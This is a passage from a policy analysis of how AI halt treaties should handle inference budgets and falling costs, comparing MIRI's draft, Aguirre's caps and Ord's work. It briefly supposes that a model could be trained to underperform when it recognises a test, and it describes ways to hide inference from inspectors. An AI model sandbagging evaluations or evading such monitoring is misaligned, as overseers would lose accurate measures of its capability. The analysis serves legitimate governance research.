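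Cheaper inference also doesn't reduce other costs. In GDPval, an expert's review of one piece of work cost $86. In METR's NanoGPT study, chips for experiments made up 70–90% of the agents' costs in most runs. If tokens account for the remaining 10–30%, a tenfold fall in their price cuts the total by only 9–27%. Under a rule that counts all costs, a domain with large non-token costs would therefore take longer to pass than the delay table suggests.

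### Why a price is not a measure of compute

A model's price depends on who sells it and how they charge. Zhu found that one model was sold at release at a discounted launch price by its developer, at a standard price on a marketplace, and at other prices by resellers. Developers also charge different amounts for different kinds of tokens. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the cost of programming tasks at the list prices of Kimi K3, an open model. At the low effort setting, stored text that the model had already processed made up 90% of the tokens but 27% of the cost, while the text it wrote made up less than 4% of the tokens but more than half of the cost. Each written token cost about 50 times as much as a stored one. A developer with a different price list would charge a different total for the same work.

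Falling prices can also exaggerate how much less computing a task needs. Gundlach and colleagues separate the causes by comparing proprietary models with open ones, which many companies can run and which therefore leave less room for profit. On the mathematics test, they found an 11.7-fold yearly fall overall and a 4.7-fold fall for open models. They attribute the difference, a factor of about 2.5, to competition. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 1.4 and more efficient models for the remaining 3.3:

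2.5 × 1.4 × 3.3 ≈ 11.7

The split is rough, because the open models may have improved at a different pace. If it is about right, a customer with a fixed budget could buy nearly 12 times as many answers after a year, while a developer with a fixed set of chips could produce only about 3.3 times as many. An agreement about how many copies a developer can run would therefore have to track the chips as well as the price.

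## Writing a budget into a threshold for halting AI training

A larger budget can push a system across a generality threshold without any new training. In the opening example, the agent fails with a $10,000 budget and passes with $100,000. If passing that task gives the agent a majority of the domains, the parties to the agreement have to stop training, even though the developer finished training this model before the test began.

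### What a halt on training leaves in place

Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Running the model after training doesn't change them, whether the run costs $10,000 or $100,000. The agent could therefore have scored 80 as soon as its training finished, but the tester discovered this only later, by paying for a longer run.

A halt on training stops the developer from changing those weights or producing new ones, but it does not delete the files or switch off the chips. The day after the halt begins, anyone with access to the model and $100,000 can still get a score of 80. Over time they may get that score for less, and a better harness can raise the score, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

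If the developer has published the weights, nobody can recall every copy. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of MIRI's draft treaty, which limits the training of new models to 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had exceeded that limit by mid-2025. They consider it infeasible to stop people from using these models, since many are openly available. The draft instead limits any further training of existing models to 10²³ operations, so that nobody can improve them much.

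A halt would still prevent developers from training better models. It would also slow the fall in costs, since most of that fall comes from new models. The $100,000 result would remain available but would probably stay expensive for longer.

### What the halt proposals say

MIRI's draft defines artificial superintelligence as AI so far above human cognitive performance that it could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". The definition has no limit on cost or time. Nobody has to test a system against it before the restrictions apply, because the draft bans large training runs from the start and treats unauthorised ones as attempts to build superintelligence.

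Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training according to what the resulting system can do, but nobody can reliably predict that in advance. A halt trigger based on human performance has the same problem. Testers can compare a model with people only after it has been trained, so the first system to cross the threshold already exists when the halt begins.

The draft allows people to keep running existing models. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not find it obvious that these models were capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer. They say that if someone trained a model that could cause a catastrophe through inference alone, governments would have to control inference as well as training, using more invasive measures.

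*The Closing Window* (2026) describes what those measures would involve under a regime based on the same draft. Inspectors would have to detect forbidden work, such as developing biological weapons, or verify that chips ran only approved models. They would also have to monitor even small clusters of chips. The paper warns that this could be prohibitively difficult, and that avoiding training such models at all would cost far less.

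The judgement from August 2025 may already be out of date. In TasteVal, several models from 2026 did at least as well as human experts at choosing and interpreting small AI research experiments.

Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* proposes direct limits on inference. In an earlier chapter, he requires "full" AGI to do roughly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level. He expects such a system to be much faster and cheaper than people, but does not make this a condition. Speed is one of several ways his "superintelligence" might surpass humans. He gives OpenAI's o3 with added tools as a possible example of expert-level AI in some fields, so he apparently counts what a model can do with a good harness.

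Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* proposes hard caps of 10²⁷ total operations for any AI output and 10²⁰ operations per second for any system, the peak speed of about 100,000 H100 chips. Developers would also report the estimated energy use and financial cost of each output, and a treaty body could compare that cost with human wages.

According to Keep the Future Human's *Compute accounting technical details*, the total for an output includes the computation used to train the model and every later computation that could have changed the result. If a program chooses the best of 1,000 attempts, the 999 rejected ones count too, since a different result on any of them could have changed the choice. If a developer uses 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model, the 10²⁷ limit leaves the same amount for any single answer, enough for 58 days at the maximum speed. However, the essay's table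 of risk levels applies the limit only to training, so it is unclear whether a very long run after training would break the rule.

The superintelligence statement of October 2025, which tens of thousands of people signed, is less specific. As Scher and colleagues quote it, it calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable. Neither condition involves cost, speed or inference.

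*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes banning the development of systems that use more than an agreed amount of computation. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds that four set numerical limits. Their caps on total training computation range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Only Miotti and Aguirre also cap computing speed, at 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations per second.

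Neither MIRI's nor Aguirre's definition includes a budget for comparing AI with humans. Their numerical limits apply to computation, which inspectors can measure without testing people.

### How inference weakens a limit on training compute

Limiting training compute does not settle how capable a model can become when someone spends more on running it. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ operations that uses 10,000 times more inference and performs like one trained with 10²⁷. In his earlier Forethought essay, he offers a rule of thumb for such comparisons:

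log₁₀ E = log₁₀ T + 0.7 log₁₀ k

T is the computation used in training, k is the factor by which inference increases, and E is the training computation that would have given the same performance. In Ord's example, log₁₀ E = 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, which he rounds to 27. A model that just meets the limit in MIRI's draft could therefore perform like one trained with about 600 times as much computation.

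The 0.7 is uncertain. Ord cites research suggesting that a tenfold increase in inference can improve performance as much as a 3- to 10-fold increase in training. Over four tenfold increases in inference, that gives a range of roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁸.

The rule also fails once performance reaches a plateau. Ord says this often happens after inference has grown by a few powers of ten, and that more computation will not help after that. Getting past a plateau takes substantial research and engineering, though Ord notes that o3 could use 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model.

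A halt on training might not stop research on better harnesses. MIRI's draft restricts research that would bring superintelligence materially closer, but its definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes techniques, such as prompting, that leave the weights unchanged. The treaty's technical body would have to decide whether to allow it. Scher and colleagues themselves say that an innovation that made much better use of inference would pose a major risk to the agreement.

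Ord became less pessimistic about training-compute thresholds during 2025. In the Forethought essay, he warned that inference scaling threatened to "break this entire approach". By October he described it as a complication, because models with the most training also benefit from extra inference and the most capable systems will probably still need a lot of training. This is a good reason to keep a limit on training compute, but it doesn't justify treating every model below the limit as safe.

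Changing the threshold is difficult. Ord considers a lower limit for models whose developers have trained them to make good use of long runs, but he thinks this would make the threshold less clear. He also suggests testing what models can do with large inference budgets. He says regulators could use such tests to identify models of concern under the European Union's AI Act, but not under California's law, SB 53.

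Existing rules do little to limit inference. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the EU AI Act, a since-revoked US executive order and the UK's voluntary code of practice. All three focus on training compute, and none attaches an obligation to inference. The review is narrow, and it calls all three "silent", which is too strong for the European rules as a whole. Ord points out that the EU's Code of Practice, which explains how developers can comply with the Act, requires them to account for inference compute when assessing a model's risks, though that is different from limiting how much anyone may run the model.

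### An invented count across ten domains

Suppose an agreement covers ten domains and requires a halt once a system matches experts in six of them. The system under test matches them in seven domains, at 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 3, 8 and 40 times the experts' cost. In the other three, it doesn't match them at any budget. The table shows how many domains count towards the trigger now and after the price of running the system falls tenfold.

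| Spending limit | Domains at today's price | Domains after a tenfold price fall |
|---|---|---|
| Human cost | 4, no halt | 6, halt |
| Ten times human cost | 6, halt | 7, halt |
| Any cost | 7, halt | 7, halt |

The agreement requires six domains, so the result depends on the sixth-cheapest, where the system costs eight times as much as an expert. The halt begins now under any limit of at least eight times human cost. Under a limit equal to human cost, it begins once the system's price has fallen eightfold, which takes about 11 months if costs fall tenfold a year, or about four years at Zhu's rate of 40% a year. If the agreement required seven domains, the system would trigger a halt today only under the any-budget rule.

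The choice of human worker can matter even more. In METR's example of a software repair, an outside contractor's fix cost 16 times as much as the maintainer's. Suppose the ratios above use contractors' prices, and the parties switch to maintainers' prices that are one-sixteenth as high in every domain. The system's relative cost then rises 16-fold, so it matches experts in none of the domains at human cost, in only three at ten times human cost, and still in seven at any cost. These figures are only illustrative, since a single repair is weak evidence about ten domains.

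### Clauses that set the budget

Drafters could deal with the budget through several kinds of clauses. Some set a spending limit and others determine when to test or what to restrict, so drafters could combine them.

| Clause | Who measures what | Main risk of error |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed multiple of human cost | The treaty body prices both human and AI work in every domain | A wrong human price changes the count |
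| Fixed sum per task | The treaty body prices only the AI's work | The limit is too low for long tasks and too high for short ones |
| Testing until the score stops rising | Testers run the AI on larger and larger budgets | They mistake a temporary plateau for a permanent one |
| Warning line at a high budget, halt at human cost | The treaty body prices both sides and applies two limits | AI advances too far between the warning and the halt |
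| Scheduled retesting | Testers repeat the test on existing models | A model crosses the line between tests |
| Limits on inference | Inspectors measure how much computing chips do | The limit blocks harmless work or misses hidden chips |

**A fixed multiple of human cost** lets the parties halt training before AI is as cheap as people. But a developer could escape the halt by raising its price. In the ten-domain example, an increase of just over 25% would push the sixth domain from eight times human cost to more than ten, leaving only five domains within the budget. The treaty body could prevent this by measuring chip-hours and pricing them at its own standard rate.

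A fixed sum, such as $10,000 per task, avoids the need to price human work but can give strange results. If people charge $50,000 for a project and an AI system does it equally well for $25,000, the system fails even though it costs half as much. If a person charges $100 for a short task and the system costs $4,000, the system passes at 40 times the human price.

The result also depends on how the testers divide the work. Splitting a project into 100 tasks gives the system 100 times the budget, so a developer that wanted to avoid a halt would argue for testing whole projects. As computing gets cheaper, the same sum will buy more inference, so the clause will gradually become more like the any-budget rule unless the parties reduce the sum.

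**Testing until the score stops rising** avoids prices. Testers could stop when the score curve is flat by McFadyen and colleagues' measure. In the ten-domain example, this should find all seven domains if the testers can afford to keep testing long enough.

A developer could make the score level off early by supplying a harness that loses the model's notes, or by training the model to do badly when it recognises a test. Testers would need to build their own harnesses and look for signs of deliberate failure. Even without such manipulation, a plateau may last only until someone finds a better way to run the model. The clause can also cause a halt over results that cost more than anyone would pay, so the parties would probably still want a maximum budget.

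**A warning line** set at a higher budget could give governments time to prepare for a halt set at human cost. MIRI's draft similarly sets two limits for training, with monitoring above 10²² operations and a ban above 10²⁴. In the ten-domain example, AI has already reached a warning line at ten times human cost, and the halt begins once the price has fallen eightfold. That could take 11 months if prices fall tenfold a year, but only about six months at the 75-fold yearly rate that Epoch AI found for new capabilities. The draft gives countries 120 days to find their large clusters of AI chips and move them into declared facilities, so even six months might be enough for that step.

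Developers might use the same months to finish training as many models as they could, and one of these might go well beyond human level before the halt took effect. The warning would be safer if it also came with restrictions, such as requiring official approval for every large training run. Developers could also keep their prices above human cost to delay the halt, so this clause needs standard prices too.

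**Scheduled retesting** can catch existing models that cross the line as prices fall and harnesses improve. If costs fall tenfold a year, a domain where AI costs three times as much as a human could reach 0.3 times before the next annual test. With a test every three months, costs would fall by a factor of only about 1.8 between tests. A developer might withdraw a model from sale just before a test, so the treaty body should keep testing any model whose weights still exist. It would also need new tasks each time, because developers could train later models on the old tasks.

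Retesting can also lower the count. If a chip shortage raised prices tenfold after the halt began, the number of domains at human cost would fall from six back to four. Finke notes that most proposals to limit AI development envisage an eventual end to the agreement. This one would have to state whether a price rise could end the halt. Resuming training for that reason would make little sense, because the model would be as capable as before. The conditions that Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting restrictions are about safety, such as a years-long record of solving problems in aligning AI with human intentions.

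### Limits on running existing models

Of these clauses, only limits on inference would restrict what people can do with a model that has already passed. Aguirre suggests chips that perform a licensed amount of inference and then stop until a regulator renews permission. Regulators could also use the chips to impose a speed limit, or refuse permission to run a particular model.

Aguirre's proposed caps are far too high to prevent the agent's $100,000 run. At $2.50 an hour for an H100, the price Jaffe and Sherburn used, 100,000 chips cost $250,000 an hour. A developer that could divide the work among that many chips could therefore spend $100,000 in less than half an hour without exceeding the speed cap. The money would buy 40,000 chip-hours, or at most about 1.4 × 10²³ operations, which is thousands of times below the 10²⁷ cap. He chose these caps to prevent runaway superintelligence, so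 a treaty meant to block expensive human-level work would need much lower ones.

Lower caps would be hard to enforce because a cluster too small to require monitoring can still run expensive inference. MIRI's draft requires monitoring only for clusters with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s. At $2.50 an hour each, 16 of these chips cost $40 an hour, so they could do the $100,000 run in 2,500 hours, or about 15 weeks, if the model fitted in their memory. But Scher and colleagues calculate that the same cluster would need two years to train a model up to the prohibited threshold.

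Ord points out that inference is also easier than training to spread across several sites. A developer could therefore hide the size of a long run by dividing it among data centres. Aguirre's method of counting stops tracing earlier AI output once a person has significantly changed it, so a company could also keep the total low by having employees edit intermediate results.

Ansari rates 20 possible ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference. Major providers already use the basic technology for 15 of them commercially, but none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself. The ratings are one researcher's judgements, although a second person checked seven and agreed exactly on five. Ansari also warns that monitoring individual requests intrudes on users' privacy much more than monitoring training runs does.

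Ord raises a more basic objection in the Forethought essay. A training-compute threshold is meant to separate dangerous models from safe ones, while a threshold that includes inference depends on how someone uses the model. The same $100,000 might pay for a cyberattack or a mathematical proof. A limit on compute alone would block both, and to allow the proof, inspectors would need to know what the model was doing.

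These difficulties support Scher and colleagues' view that governments should stop training before a dangerous model exists. A trigger based on test results can fire only after at least one model has passed, but drafters can make it fire earlier by testing with high budgets or requiring fewer domains. In the ten-domain example, a trigger that required only five domains would fire at three times human cost instead of eight times. The parties would then have to accept a halt while the system still failed to match experts in the other five domains at that budget.
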